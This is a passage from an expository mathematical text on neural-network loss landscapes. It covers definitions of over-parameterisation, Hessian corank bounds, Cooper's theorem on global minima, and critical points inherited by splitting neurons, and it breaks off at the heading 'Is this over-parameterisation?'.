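The most common meaning is *more parameters than data*: p > kn, where kn is the number of label values the network has to match. The 31-parameter network meets this condition with 20 training samples but not with 100. The image classifier has 79,510 parameters, more than the 60,000 training images in MNIST, but it does not meet the condition because its 10 outputs give it 600,000 label values to match. Luo and colleagues use essentially this definition for networks with one output. They count any network trained on a continuous distribution of inputs as under-parameterised, since the number of samples is then unlimited.

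A *very wide* network has a hidden layer with more neurons than there are training samples. The network with 10 hidden neurons is very wide with 8 samples but not with 20. In the 2020 paper on critical points, Cooper requires every hidden layer to be this wide and notes that networks used in practice are narrower. Cooper distinguishes this regime from a mild one, where p is of the same order as n and the width is about √n, and from an extreme one, where the width grows like a power of n. A network whose last hidden layer has m > n neurons also has more parameters than data, because its output layer alone has (m + 1)k parameters.

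A network has *redundant neurons* if a smaller network computes the same function. This depends on the parameter values as well as the architecture. If two of the 10 neurons have the same input weight and bias, a single neuron with the sum of their output weights can replace them. If all the weights are non-zero and no two neurons have the same input weight and bias, even after flipping the signs of both, no smaller tanh network computes the same function. Papers on teacher–student problems, in which one network learns from the outputs of another, often use "over-parameterised" to mean something close to having redundant neurons. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) describes earlier work in which "mild overparameterisation" turns poor local minima into saddles. In that work, the student has a few more neurons than the teacher, so the extra neurons are redundant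 at a perfect fit. The paper itself studies an expected loss, for which a network can never have more parameters than data.

The last meaning, *redundant parameterisation*, depends only on the architecture and the activation function. The parameterisation is redundant if D, the dimension of the set of functions that the network can compute, is less than p. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by any positive number c and dividing its output weight by c leaves the function unchanged. This removes one dimension for each of the 10 neurons, so the ReLU version of the network has D = 21. *On Minimal Representations of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Dereich and Kassing, 2021) contrasts this with an older result for tanh. If a tanh network has no redundant neurons, only finitely many networks of the same size compute the same function, and they differ only by reordering neurons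 or flipping the signs of a neuron's weights and bias. The tanh version therefore has D = 31.

With the same layer sizes throughout, the four conditions come apart:

| Activation | Samples | Hidden neurons | More parameters than data | Very wide | Redundant neurons | Redundant parameterisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 8 | all different | yes | yes | no | no |
| tanh | 20 | all different | yes | no | no | no |
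| tanh | 100 | two identical | no | no | yes | no |
| ReLU | 100 | all different | no | no | no | yes |
| tanh | 100 | all different | no | no | no | no |

### Counting at an exact fit

For the squared loss, the counting argument takes only a few lines. Drop the factor 1/2n, so that L is the plain sum of squared errors. Write F(θ) for the vector of all kn outputs on the training set, y for the vector of labels, and r = F(θ) − y for the errors. Let J be the kn by p matrix of first derivatives of F. Then

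L = ‖r‖²

∇L = 2Jᵀr

H = 2JᵀJ + 2 Σⱼ rⱼ ∇²Fⱼ

where j runs over the kn outputs. At an exact fit r = 0, so the point is critical, H = 2JᵀJ and, as before, the kernel of H is the kernel of J. J has kn rows, so its rank is at most kn, and its kernel has dimension at least p − kn. Therefore

corank of H ≥ p − kn

With 20 samples, the Hessian of the 31-parameter network's loss has a corank of at least 11 at every exact fit. With 100 samples, the lower bound is −69, which is uninformative because a corank is never negative.

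The corank equals the bound exactly when the rows of J are linearly independent. If two samples have the same input, for example, J has two identical rows and the corank is larger than the bound.

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the count is easy to see. A linear model with p parameters outputs the inner product of its parameter vector θ with the input. Its only training sample has a vector of ones as input and the label 1. The exact fits are the vectors θ whose entries sum to 1, which form a flat surface of dimension p − 1. Every entry of the Hessian is 2, so it has rank 1 and corank p − 1, as the count predicts.

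Different values of θ in this solution set give different linear functions, so the set contains no redundant parameterisations in the sense defined above, although Araya and colleagues say it contains many. The functions agree on the one training input, but many of them would differ on a second sample. With p independent inputs, the corank would be zero.

More data cannot remove degeneracy caused by a redundant parameterisation. If J had rank greater than D at some point, the outputs near that point would form a set with more than D dimensions, which is impossible. So at an exact fit the corank is at least p − D, however many samples there are. Singh and colleagues point out this kind of redundancy in the linear networks they analyse, where the number of parameters grows with the squares of the layer widths, far faster than the rank of H.

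A linear network with 64 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons, 10 outputs and no biases has 17,400 parameters, but it can only compute functions given by a 10 by 64 matrix, so D = 640. The corank at an exact fit is therefore at least 17,400 − 640 = 16,760. With 100 samples, comparing parameters with labels gives a slightly weaker bound of 16,400. With 10,000 samples, that comparison gives no useful bound, but the bound of 16,760 still holds. *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) proves a bound of the same form for convolutional networks, whose neurons share weights across positions in an image. The rank of the Gauss-Newton term is at most q(d + k − q), where q is the smallest layer size, including the input and output. This is the dimension of the set of k by d matrices with rank at most q, and it does not depend on n.

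The ReLU network with 31 parameters has a corank of at least 10 at any exact fit where the second derivatives exist, because p − D = 10. *A proof of convergence for the gradient descent optimization method* (2021) finds a corank one higher than this for certain piecewise linear targets. With one input and m ReLU neurons, some global minima form a smooth surface of dimension m + 1, on which H has corank m + 1. For m = 10 the corank is 11. Counting gave the same number for 20 samples, but here the loss covers a whole interval of inputs. Rescaling the neurons accounts for 10 of the 11 dimensions. The other arises because one neuron is active on the entire interval, so changing its bias shifts the output by a constant, as changing the output bias does.

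### Cooper's theorem on global minima

*The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves that if p > kn and the outputs depend smoothly on the parameters, the set of exact fits is generically a smooth surface of dimension p − kn, possibly empty. A lower bound on the corank doesn't establish this. The theorem holds for any architecture. Cooper states it for one output and distinct inputs, then notes the extension to k outputs.

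The proof uses regular values. A label vector y is a regular value of F if J has full rank kn at every θ with F(θ) = y. At such a θ, some kn columns of J are linearly independent, so by the implicit function theorem we can solve F(θ) = y for the corresponding kn parameters in terms of the other p − kn, which can vary freely nearby. The exact fits therefore form a smooth surface of dimension p − kn.

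By Sard's theorem, the values of F that are not regular form a set of zero volume in the kn-dimensional space of labels, so y is usually a regular value. If it isn't, there are regular values arbitrarily close to it, and Cooper moves the labels to one of these without changing the inputs. "Generically" therefore means that, for fixed inputs, the conclusion holds for almost every choice of labels but can fail for a particular one.

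The network with output awx shows both cases. On one sample with x = 1, F(a, w) = aw and J = (w, a). J loses rank only at the origin, where F = 0, so 0 is the only label that is not a regular value. This is why the exact fits form the smooth hyperbola aw = 1 for the label 1 but two crossing lines, a = 0 and w = 0, for the label 0. Changing the label from 0 to 0.001 replaces the two lines with a hyperbola.

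When the labels are a regular value of the map from parameters to outputs, the rows of J are independent at every exact fit, so the corank is exactly p − kn. The kernel of H is then the tangent space of the surface of exact fits, and the loss is Morse–Bott there. Cooper gets the same count geometrically, by treating this surface as the intersection of kn surfaces, one for each label value, that cross at non-zero angles.

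The theorem does not guarantee that an exact fit exists. A label vector that the network cannot produce counts as a regular value, because the condition on J applies to no points at all. Existence needs a separate argument, and Cooper gives one for networks with one output whose last hidden layer has at least n neurons. It assumes an activation that is zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones:

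1. Choose a direction in input space along which the n inputs have different positions, and sort them by position.
2. Give all the neurons this direction as their input weights. Set their biases so that the first neuron is active on every sample, the second on all but the first sample, and so on.
3. The n by n matrix of neuron outputs is then triangular with non-zero diagonal entries, so it is invertible. Solve for the output weights that produce the labels.

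*Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks* (Constantinescu and Popescu, 2024) extends this to nearly any activation. One hidden layer of n neurons can fit any n labels at distinct inputs unless the activation is a polynomial of degree n − 2 or less. This width is sufficient but not necessary, and Cooper expects exact fits to exist in much narrower networks.

When p < kn, J can never have rank kn, so no label vector that the network can produce is a regular value. By Sard's theorem, these vectors together have zero volume, so almost no labels allow an exact fit. Any exact fit must come from labels with some special structure. The bound p − kn is also negative in this case, and therefore vacuous.

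### When the labels have structure

Real labels can be special, and then the set of exact fits can differ from Cooper's description. In the simplest case, every label is the same number c. A network with one hidden layer fits these labels exactly when all its weights are zero and its output bias is c. Each hidden neuron ignores the input, so all n rows of J are identical and H has a single positive eigenvalue. For the 31-parameter network with 8 samples, the corank at this point is 30, compared with p − kn = 23.

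This case contradicts a corollary by Constantinescu and Popescu that omits the word "generically". They state that for networks with one hidden layer of at least n neurons, H has exactly n positive eigenvalues at every exact fit. This requires the rows of J to be independent at every exact fit, but their proof shows independence only at one conveniently chosen parameter setting, which need not be an exact fit.

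Labels that come from a smaller network are also special. For example, Luo and colleagues fit a six-parameter network of two exponential neurons to data from a single neuron. For generic labels, Cooper's theorem gives a surface of dimension 6 − n when n < 6. But some parameter settings reproduce the single neuron at every input, so they fit the data however many samples there are. These settings include the line on which both neurons share the target's input weights, and two planes. On one plane, the first neuron copies the target and the second has output weight zero, with any input weights. On the other, the neurons exchange roles.

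On most of each plane, J has rank 4 once there are enough samples in suitable positions. The four independent derivatives are those with respect to the copied neuron's three parameters and the silent neuron's output weight. The corank is therefore 2, which equals the dimension of the plane. With 100 samples the corank is still 2, while p − kn is −94. Luo and colleagues show that with four suitable samples, there are no other exact fits near most points of the planes.

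Dereich and Kassing point out that the exact fits need not form a smooth surface either. Their example has one input, one ReLU neuron and a target that is zero everywhere. A network fits this target if its output weight and output bias are zero, or if its input weight is zero and the output bias cancels the neuron's constant output. Each condition gives a two-dimensional set, and the two sets cross at the origin. The example shows that the assumptions of Cooper's theorem exclude some simple learning problems. It doesn't contradict the theorem, since the activation has a kink, there are infinitely many input values, and a target of zero is special.

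### Away from an exact fit

At a critical point with non-zero loss, the Gauss-Newton term 2JᵀJ still has a corank of at least p − kn, but the residual term no longer vanishes and can fill in the missing rank. A network with two tanh neurons, no biases and one training sample, with x = 1 and y = 1, is enough to show this. Its loss is

L = (a₁ tanh w₁ + a₂ tanh w₂ − 1)²

There are four parameters and one label, so an exact fit has a corank of at least 3. At the origin, the output is 0 and the error is r = −1. The derivative of the output with respect to aᵢ is tanh wᵢ, and the derivative with respect to wᵢ is aᵢ(1 − tanh² wᵢ). All four derivatives vanish at the origin, so it is a critical point and the Gauss-Newton term is the zero matrix.

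The only second derivatives of the output that survive are those with respect to the pairs a₁, w₁ and a₂, w₂, and both are 1. Multiplying them by 2r = −2 gives the Hessian, with the parameters in the order a₁, w₁, a₂, w₂:

| | a₁ | w₁ | a₂ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| w₁ | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| w₂ | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Each 2 by 2 block has eigenvalues 2 and −2. The eigenvalues of H are therefore 2, 2, −2 and −2, and the corank is 0.

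With m neurons and the same single sample, H at the origin has m eigenvalues equal to 2 and m equal to −2, so the origin is still a non-degenerate saddle. This is true even with a thousand neurons, when the network has 2,000 parameters and only one label to fit.

This network has more parameters than data and is very wide. At the origin it also has redundant neurons, because it computes the zero function, which needs no neurons. Replacing tanh with the identity makes the parameterisation redundant too, because every function the network can compute is then a multiple of x, so D = 1. The Hessian at the origin stays the same, because tanh z and z have the same value and slope at zero. So all four kinds of over-parameterisation can hold at once at a critical point whose corank is zero.

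The parameter count still constrains the eigenvalues of H when the loss is small but not zero. By Weyl's inequality, at least p − kn of them are no larger in absolute value than the largest absolute eigenvalue of the residual term. This limit shrinks as the errors shrink, provided that the second derivatives of the outputs stay bounded. In the four-parameter example the limit is 2, and all four eigenvalues have absolute value exactly 2.

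### Very wide networks

Cooper's 2020 paper claims that if the hidden layers have more than n neurons, H has at least (m + 1 − n)k zero eigenvalues at every critical point, including saddles with non-zero loss. Here m is the width of the last hidden layer. The four-parameter network has no biases, so the claim does not cover it. One has to follow the proof to see whether the bound holds for networks with biases.

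Suppose all the parameters before the output layer are fixed. Let Φ be the matrix with one row for each of the n samples, containing the m outputs of the last hidden layer and a 1 for the output bias. Changing the weights and bias of one output by a vector u changes that output by Φu on the samples. Since Φ has m + 1 columns and n rows, at least m + 1 − n linearly independent choices of u leave the output unchanged on every sample. With k outputs, every point in parameter space therefore lies on a flat subspace of dimension at least (m + 1 − n)k on which the loss is constant. This part of the argument is sound, and it applies to non-critical points too.

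Cooper then chooses coordinates so that the first c = (m + 1 − n)k of them run along the flat subspace. The second derivatives among these coordinates are zero, so H has a c by c block of zeros in one corner. Cooper concludes from this that H has at least c zero eigenvalues. That step is valid if H has no negative eigenvalues but can fail when H has eigenvalues of both signs. For example, the Hessian of 2xy has a zero in its top-left corner, but its eigenvalues are 2 and −2.

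The bound therefore holds at every local minimum and, by the same reasoning, at every local maximum. At exact fits it adds nothing to p − kn, which is always at least as large. For the 79,510-parameter classifier trained on 50 images, the bound gives at least 510 zero eigenvalues, while p − kn gives at least 79,010. The bound is useful at local minima with non-zero loss, which p − kn doesn't cover.

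At saddles, the biases do matter. Take one hidden layer and one output, with a smooth activation σ. For neuron j, let aⱼ be its output weight and zᵢⱼ the number that σ receives on sample i, and define

gⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢ σ′(zᵢⱼ)(xᵢ, 1)

This vector has d + 1 entries, one for each input weight of the neuron and one for its bias. The gradient of L with respect to these parameters is 2aⱼgⱼ, so at a critical point either aⱼ or gⱼ is zero. A flat output direction lies in the kernel of H if it leaves aⱼ unchanged for every neuron with gⱼ ≠ 0. Each such neuron therefore removes at most one of the guaranteed m + 1 − n dimensions. But it also has aⱼ = 0, so changing its input weights and bias in any direction perpendicular to gⱼ gives a kernel direction. There are d independent directions of this kind, so the neuron adds at least as many dimensions as it removes, and Cooper's bound holds.

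Without a hidden bias, gⱼ has only d entries and the neuron gives back d − 1 dimensions. With a single input, that is zero, which is why the four-parameter example works. A network of three tanh neurons shows the effect of the hidden biases. It is trained on two samples, with label 1 at x = 1 and label −1 at x = −1, and the bound is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. If the network has an output bias but no hidden biases, H at the origin has four eigenvalues of 4 and three of −4, so the corank is 0. With hidden biases, the corank at the origin is 3, because the two errors cancel in the mixed second derivative with respect to each hidden bias and its output weight.

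With more than one output, biases are not enough. A neuron then has a separate vector gⱼ for each output and can remove several dimensions while giving back none. The following example has two outputs, one input, m tanh neurons and every bias, as in Cooper's setting. Write t₁ = tanh 1 ≈ 0.76 and t₂ = tanh 2 ≈ 0.96, and use these four samples:

| Input | Label for output 1 | Label for output 2 |
|---|---|---|
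| −2 | −1 | t₁ |
| −1 | 1 | −t₂ |
| 1 | 1 | t₂ |
| 2 | −1 | −t₁ |

When every input weight is 1 and all other parameters are 0, the outputs are zero, so the errors are the labels with their signs reversed. For each output, the errors sum to zero, and so do their products with tanh x. The gradient with respect to the output layer is therefore zero. The gradient with respect to the hidden layer is also zero, because the output weights are zero. This is therefore a critical point with nonzero loss.

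Because the output weights are zero, all second derivatives among the hidden parameters are zero, and the hidden parameters have nonzero second derivatives only with the output weights. For each neuron, the second derivative with respect to its bias and its weight for output 1 is about −1.40. The second derivative with respect to its input weight and its weight for output 2 is about −1.19, and the two remaining cross derivatives are zero.

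Suppose that Hv = 0. The rows of H for the hidden parameters force the output-weight entries of v to be zero. The rows for the output biases, whose diagonal entries are 8, then force the output-bias entries to be zero. Finally, the rows for the output weights force the hidden-parameter entries to be zero. So v = 0 and the corank is 0.

This holds for every m. With 10 neurons, the network has 42 parameters and Cooper's formula gives 14 zero eigenvalues, but the Hessian has none. By the Morse lemma, a non-degenerate critical point is isolated, so the example also shows that very wide networks can have isolated saddles, a question Cooper left open.

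Such saddles occupy very little of parameter space. Cooper shows that any critical point where the n vectors of hidden outputs are linearly independent is an exact fit, and cites a proof by Nguyen and colleagues that, for a class of smooth activations, the vectors are independent at almost all parameter settings. In the example, all the neurons are identical, so the vectors are far from independent. The saddle also has negative eigenvalues, so gradient descent can escape along some directions. It disproves the claim that every critical point of a very wide network is degenerate, but it isn't evidence that such networks are hard to train.

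### Which networks the count covers

Parameter counting proves that exact fits are degenerate when p > kn and that local minima are degenerate when the last hidden layer has at least n neurons. It does not prove that saddles are degenerate, and it proves nothing about networks with plentiful data. In the 2020 paper, Cooper writes that modern networks essentially always have more parameters than data points. Araya and colleagues still describe deep learning similarly in 2026, and their examples of modern networks include GPT-3.

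This description is doubtful for language models. Meterez and colleagues trained their 150-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens, and each prediction has one output for every entry in the vocabulary, typically tens of thousands. So kn exceeds p by a factor of at least several hundred thousand, and the bound would give no information even if the model fitted its data perfectly.

The counting argument is weaker still for classifiers and language models, which train on cross-entropy, because even a good fit need not make the residual term negligible. Counting still gives a bound for the Gauss-Newton term. Adding the same number to all k outputs leaves the loss unchanged, so each of the n samples contributes at most k − 1 to the term's rank, and its corank is at least p − (k − 1)n. This bound also becomes uninformative once (k − 1)n reaches p, which is why Arjevani rejects it as a general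 explanation of the observed spectra.

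## Degenerate points inherited from narrower networks

Copying a neuron in a narrow network usually turns a critical point of that network into a line of critical points of a wider network, and every point on the line is degenerate. This argument does not depend on the number of training samples, and it covers some of the cases that parameter counting leaves out.

Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer. They showed that a critical point of a network with m − 1 hidden neurons gives many lines of critical points in a network with m, and that these lines can cause plateaus, stretches of training in which the loss hardly falls. Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, extended the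 construction to networks of any depth and to more than one extra neuron. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, then stated a general embedding principle, that every critical point of a network has a corresponding critical point in any wider network of the same depth, and that the two compute the same function.

### Two ways to add a neuron

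A critical embedding is a map that sends every critical point of a narrow network to a critical point of a wider one with the same output function. In a longer paper of 2022, Zhang and colleagues also require the map to work for every data set, loss and activation function. They describe two ways of adding a single neuron:

- **Splitting** replaces a neuron by two copies with the same input weights and bias. If the original neuron has output weight a, the copies have output weights (1 − α)a and αa, where α can be any real number.
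- **Adding a null neuron** introduces a neuron whose input weights and output weights are all zero. Its bias β can have any value.

For splitting, the proof is short. Take a network with one hidden layer and one output, and let z = w·x + b be the number that the chosen neuron's activation function receives. Together the two copies contribute

(1 − α)aσ(z) + αaσ(z) = aσ(z)

to the output, which is what the original neuron contributed. The output is therefore the same for every input x.

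Now write ℓ′ᵢ for the derivative of the loss on sample i with respect to the output. Since the outputs have not changed, neither have these derivatives. In the narrow network, the gradient with respect to the neuron's output weight and input weights is

∂L/∂a = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ σ(zᵢ)

∂L/∂w = (a/n) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ σ′(zᵢ) xᵢ

and ∂L/∂b is the second expression without the factor xᵢ. In the wide network, the derivative with respect to either copy's output weight equals ∂L/∂a. The derivatives with respect to the copies' input weights and biases are 1 − α and α times the original ones, because each copy has its own output weight in place of a. All the other derivatives stay the same. If the narrow gradient is zero, the wide gradient is therefore zero too. The same proof works in deeper networks, where the two copies' contributions to the derivatives in earlier layers add up to the original neuron's.

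A null neuron outputs the constant σ(β). Its output weight is zero, so this constant doesn't affect the network's output, and the derivatives of the loss with respect to the neuron's input weights and bias are zero. The derivative with respect to its output weight is σ(β) times the derivative with respect to the output bias, and the latter is zero at a critical point. If the network has no output bias, this last step holds only when σ(β) = 0.

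Adding a neuron that leaves the function unchanged does not always preserve criticality. Fukumizu and colleagues point this out for inactive neurons, which have output weight zero and arbitrary input weights w′ and bias b′. The derivative of the loss with respect to such a neuron's output weight is (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ σ(w′·xᵢ + b′), which is zero if the network fits the data exactly and usually nonzero otherwise.

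Repeating the two operations turns any network into any wider one, which proves the embedding principle. Null neurons also give one family of critical points without first finding a critical point of a narrower network. If a one-hidden-layer network with squared loss has all its weights set to zero and each output bias set to the average label for that output, the gradient is zero for any values of the m hidden biases. Every such network therefore has an m-dimensional set of critical points with corank at least m, for any training data.

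### A split tanh neuron

A direct calculation with a single neuron shows where the zero eigenvalue comes from. The narrow network outputs a·tanh(wx), and its weights are a critical point of the squared loss on n samples, with a ≠ 0. Write tᵢ = tanh(wxᵢ), and write sᵢ = xᵢ(1 − tᵢ²) for the derivative of tᵢ with respect to w. With errors rᵢ, the gradient is zero when

Σᵢ rᵢtᵢ = 0 and a Σᵢ rᵢsᵢ = 0

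Because a is not zero, Σᵢ rᵢsᵢ = 0.

After the split, the weights are a₁ = (1 − α)a, a₂ = αa and w₁ = w₂ = w. The direction v = (δa₁, δa₂, δw₁, δw₂) = (1, −1, 0, 0) moves output weight from one copy to the other. Hv is therefore the column of H for a₁ minus the column for a₂, and these columns are:

| Row of H | Column a₁ | Column a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1/n) Σ tᵢ² | (1/n) Σ tᵢ² |
| a₂ | (1/n) Σ tᵢ² | (1/n) Σ tᵢ² |
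| w₁ | (1/n) Σ (a₁sᵢtᵢ + rᵢsᵢ) | (1/n) Σ a₁sᵢtᵢ |
| w₂ | (1/n) Σ a₂sᵢtᵢ | (1/n) Σ (a₂sᵢtᵢ + rᵢsᵢ) |

The first two rows cancel. In the other two, the columns differ by (1/n) Σ rᵢsᵢ, which is zero. So Hv = 0 for every α and every number of samples. This holds at both minima and saddles, whether or not the loss is zero.

If a = 0, both copies have output weight zero for every α, so splitting produces one point instead of a line, and Σ rᵢsᵢ need not be zero. An example is the origin of the four-parameter tanh network with one sample, where the Hessian has corank 0.

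For a numerical example, take w = a = 1 and three samples at x = 1, 2 and 3. The network fits the labels tanh 1, tanh 2 and tanh 3 exactly. If the labels are about 0.818, 0.766 and 1.144 instead, the same weights are still a critical point, but the loss is no longer zero. Splitting the neuron evenly, with α = ½, gives these eigenvalues:

| Labels | One neuron | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | 0.866, 0.033 | 1.682, 0.017, 0, 0 |
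| Non-zero loss | 0.865, 0.018 | 1.682, 0.009, 0, −0.008 |

Repeating every sample 100 times would not change the average loss or any of these eigenvalues, although the wide network would then have 4 parameters and 300 labels.

### How many zero eigenvalues a new neuron adds

In this example, the split adds two zero eigenvalues at the exact fit but only one when the loss is not zero. Fukumizu and colleagues derived the general pattern by separating changes that the two copies share from changes in how they differ. A shared change has the same effect as a change to the original neuron, so this part of H reproduces the narrow network's Hessian. The other changes shift output weight between the copies or move their input weights apart. In suitable coordinates, the mixed second derivatives between the two kinds of change are zero. H is therefore block diagonal, and its corank is the sum of the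 coranks of the two blocks.

The differences can be chosen so that they leave the network's outputs unchanged to first order. The Gauss-Newton term is then zero on the second block, and any curvature has to come from the residual term. For the tanh neuron, move the input weights to w₁ = w + αt and w₂ = w − (1 − α)t. The first-order effects on the output cancel, and the second derivative of the loss along this path is

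α(1 − α)a · (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢuᵢ

where uᵢ is the second derivative of tanh(wxᵢ) with respect to w. This number is usually non-zero when the errors are non-zero, so pulling the weights apart usually gives no zero eigenvalue. Shifting output weight always gives one, as the calculation above showed.

At an exact fit, all the errors are zero, and so is the whole second block. The new neuron then adds one zero eigenvalue for each of its parameters, which are d input weights, a bias and k output weights. A hidden neuron in a classifier with 784 inputs and 10 outputs therefore adds 795, compared with one new zero eigenvalue at a typical critical point with non-zero loss.

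In a network with several outputs, the copies must generally share every output weight in the same proportion for the point to remain critical at non-zero loss. At an exact fit, they can divide each output weight in a different proportion. A typical split at non-zero loss still adds only one zero eigenvalue, provided that k is at most d + 2.

The corank can also vary along the line of critical points. At α = 0 or α = 1, one copy's output weight and the factor α(1 − α) are both zero. If the network has one output, the split adds as many zero eigenvalues at these points as it would at an exact fit.

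If a wide network has K more neurons than a narrow one, splitting neurons K times gives K free shares. Zhang and colleagues prove that each critical point of the narrow network then gives a K-dimensional flat surface of critical points in the wide one, provided no layer's weight matrix is entirely zero. The corank on this surface is therefore at least K.

In the 2022 paper, Zhang and colleagues also prove that a critical embedding never lowers the number of negative, zero or positive eigenvalues. For a split with a fixed α, this follows from two identities. The split maps the narrow parameters θ to Aθ, where A is a fixed matrix that sends different parameters to different points. The loss is the same before and after, so differentiating twice gives

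AᵀH(wide)A = H(narrow)

The wide loss therefore has the same curvature along Av as the narrow loss has along v, so widening the network cannot reduce the number of negative or positive eigenvalues. This argument does not extend to zero eigenvalues, because vᵀHv = 0 does not imply Hv = 0.

For those, recall that each derivative in the wide network is a fixed multiple of one in the narrow network. The wide gradient at Aθ is therefore B∇L(θ), where B is a fixed matrix and L is the narrow loss. Differentiating once gives

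H(wide)A = B·H(narrow)

So if v is in the kernel of the narrow Hessian, Av is in the kernel of the wide one. The theorem concerns only the number of eigenvalues of each sign. Their values can change, as in the table above, and a minimum can become a saddle by gaining a negative eigenvalue.

### Widening several layers at once

Splitting neurons one at a time gives K free parameters, but widening neighbouring layers together can give more. Suppose that two successive hidden layers have one neuron each, joined by a weight w, and split both neurons evenly. There are now four weights between the two pairs of copies. The following choice preserves both the output and criticality for every ε:

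| | From first copy | From second copy |
|---|---|---|
| To first copy | w/2 + ε | w/2 − ε |
| To second copy | w/2 − ε | w/2 + ε |

Each row adds up to w, so each neuron in the upper layer receives the same total input as before. Each column also adds up to w, which keeps the lower neurons' derivatives proportional to the original ones. The number ε is a free parameter in addition to the two shares.

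Zhang and colleagues define a general class of embeddings that allows all such rearrangements. If Kₗ is the number of neurons added to layer l, they estimate the dimension of the resulting set of critical points as

K + Σₗ KₗKₗ₋₁

where K is the total number of added neurons and the input and output layers contribute nothing because their sizes are fixed. Widening two hidden layers from 2 to 5 neurons each adds 3 neurons to each layer, so the estimate is 6 + 3 × 3 = 15.

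The product comes from counting equations. There are 5 × 5 = 25 weights between the two widened layers. Keeping the inputs to the upper layer correct imposes 5 × 2 = 10 equations, and keeping the derivatives in proportion imposes another 2 × 5 = 10. Four of these 20 equations follow from the others, so 16 are independent, which leaves 25 − 16 = 9 free parameters.

With one hidden layer, the products are zero and the estimate is just K. With two hidden layers that each grow from 100 to 200 neurons, the estimate is 10,200, and single splits account for only 200 of these. Zhang and colleagues call their argument heuristic. Because the shares and the weights multiply each other, the critical points generally form a curved set, and counting free parameters does not prove its dimension. The count also treats the new weights as multiples of the narrow network's weights, so it drops wherever one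 of those weights is zero.

### Embedded points in experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction that each split adds one zero eigenvalue on two networks, each with two hidden neurons. One was a tanh network fitted to points on a curve, and the other was a sigmoid network trained on Iris, a small data set of flower measurements. They trained each network with squared loss for hundreds of thousands of steps, then picked the point with the smallest gradient. The absolute values of the gradient's entries added up to 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the curve and 4 × 10⁻¹³ for Iris, far closer to a critical point than ordinary training gets. They then split one neuron evenly into two copies and into three, without further training, and calculated the Hessian's eigenvalues.

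Each extra copy added one zero eigenvalue, as predicted. The number of clearly negative eigenvalues also rose:

| Data | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Iris | 3 | 5 | 7 |

For the curve, all the eigenvalues at width 2 were positive, so the splits alone produced the degeneracy. They also turned a minimum into a saddle.

To see which critical points a slightly larger network reaches in training, they ran 200 trials at each of the widths 1, 2 and 3 on the same curve. Excluding the constant zero function, the near-critical points fell into four groups, each representing a different function. One function required a single neuron, two required two neurons and one required all three. Embedded in the width-3 network, they had coranks of 2, 1, 1 and 0, respectively. There were 50 training points and at most 10 parameters, so parameter counting would not have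 predicted any of these zero eigenvalues. The corank of 0 shows that a wider network can also have critical points it doesn't inherit.

The same researchers looked for signs that wide networks approach embedded points during training. A tanh network with 500 hidden neurons, fitted to the 50 points, stalled for a while with an output close to the best fit of a one-neuron network, then later settled close to the best fit of a three-neuron network. In another run, a ReLU network with 400 hidden neurons stalled while learning 1,000 MNIST digits. At the plateau, they discarded neurons with very small weights, sorted the rest into 58 groups with nearly parallel input weights, and replaced each group with one neuron. When training resumed, the reduced network stalled at the same loss after a few steps, and its predictions agreed with the original network's on about 98.5% of 10,000 test images.

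This is good evidence that the large network was near a point inherited from a much smaller one, but not that it had reached one exactly. Neurons were grouped together if their normalised input weights had a similarity of at least 0.9, whereas copies made by splitting a neuron have identical input weights. Both runs began from very small random weights, and the paper reports that similar behaviour is easy to find if the initial weights are small enough. The experiments don't show how often this happens with larger initial weights.

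### Counting the inherited sets

A narrow critical point can appear in a wide network in many places, because any neuron can be copied and the neurons can be listed in any order. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, counted these places for networks with one hidden layer. They start from a critical point with r neurons that have different input weights and non-zero output weights. In a network of width m, it gives

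G(r, m) = Σᵢ (−1)ʳ⁻ⁱ C(r, i) iᵐ

separate flat sets of critical points, where i runs from 1 to r and C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from r. Each set has dimension m − r. G(r, m) is the number of ways to assign m neurons to r originals so that each original has at least one copy. For example, G(2, 3) = 2³ − 2 = 6.

Global minima follow a less restrictive rule. Suppose that r* is the smallest width that fits the data exactly, and that the fit is unique apart from the order of the neurons. In a wider network, the extra neurons can be copies, but they can also have any input weights if their output weights are zero or cancel within a group. The number of flat sets that make up these global minima, T(r*, m), is therefore larger than G(r*, m). For r* = 3 and m = 4, there are 36 sets in which one neuron has a copy and 24 in which one neuron has output weight zero, for a total of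 60. At width 3, there are 3! = 6 isolated global minima, and adding one neuron joins them into a single connected set.

Şimşek and colleagues then compared the number of flat sets of global minima with the number of flat sets of critical points that have non-zero loss. When r* is large and the network has only h extra neurons, each critical point of width r* − 1 produces roughly r*/(2(h + 1)) times as many flat sets as the global minimum does. With r* = 30 and one extra neuron, the exact ratio is about 6.6. In much wider networks, the global-minimum sets are more numerous. If the narrower networks don't have too many distinct critical points, the ratio of all inherited critical sets to global-minimum sets is at most ((r* − 1)/r*)ᵐ. For r* = 4 and m = 45, that is about two in a million.

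These widths match an experiment in which networks were trained on data from a four-neuron network. With 5 neurons, only some of 50 random starts reached a global minimum, while with 45 neurons all of them did. The counts suggest an explanation for this result, but they don't give the probability that training reaches a particular set. All of these sets have zero volume in parameter space, their dimensions differ, and one set can attract many more training runs than another.

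### Is this over-parameterisation?

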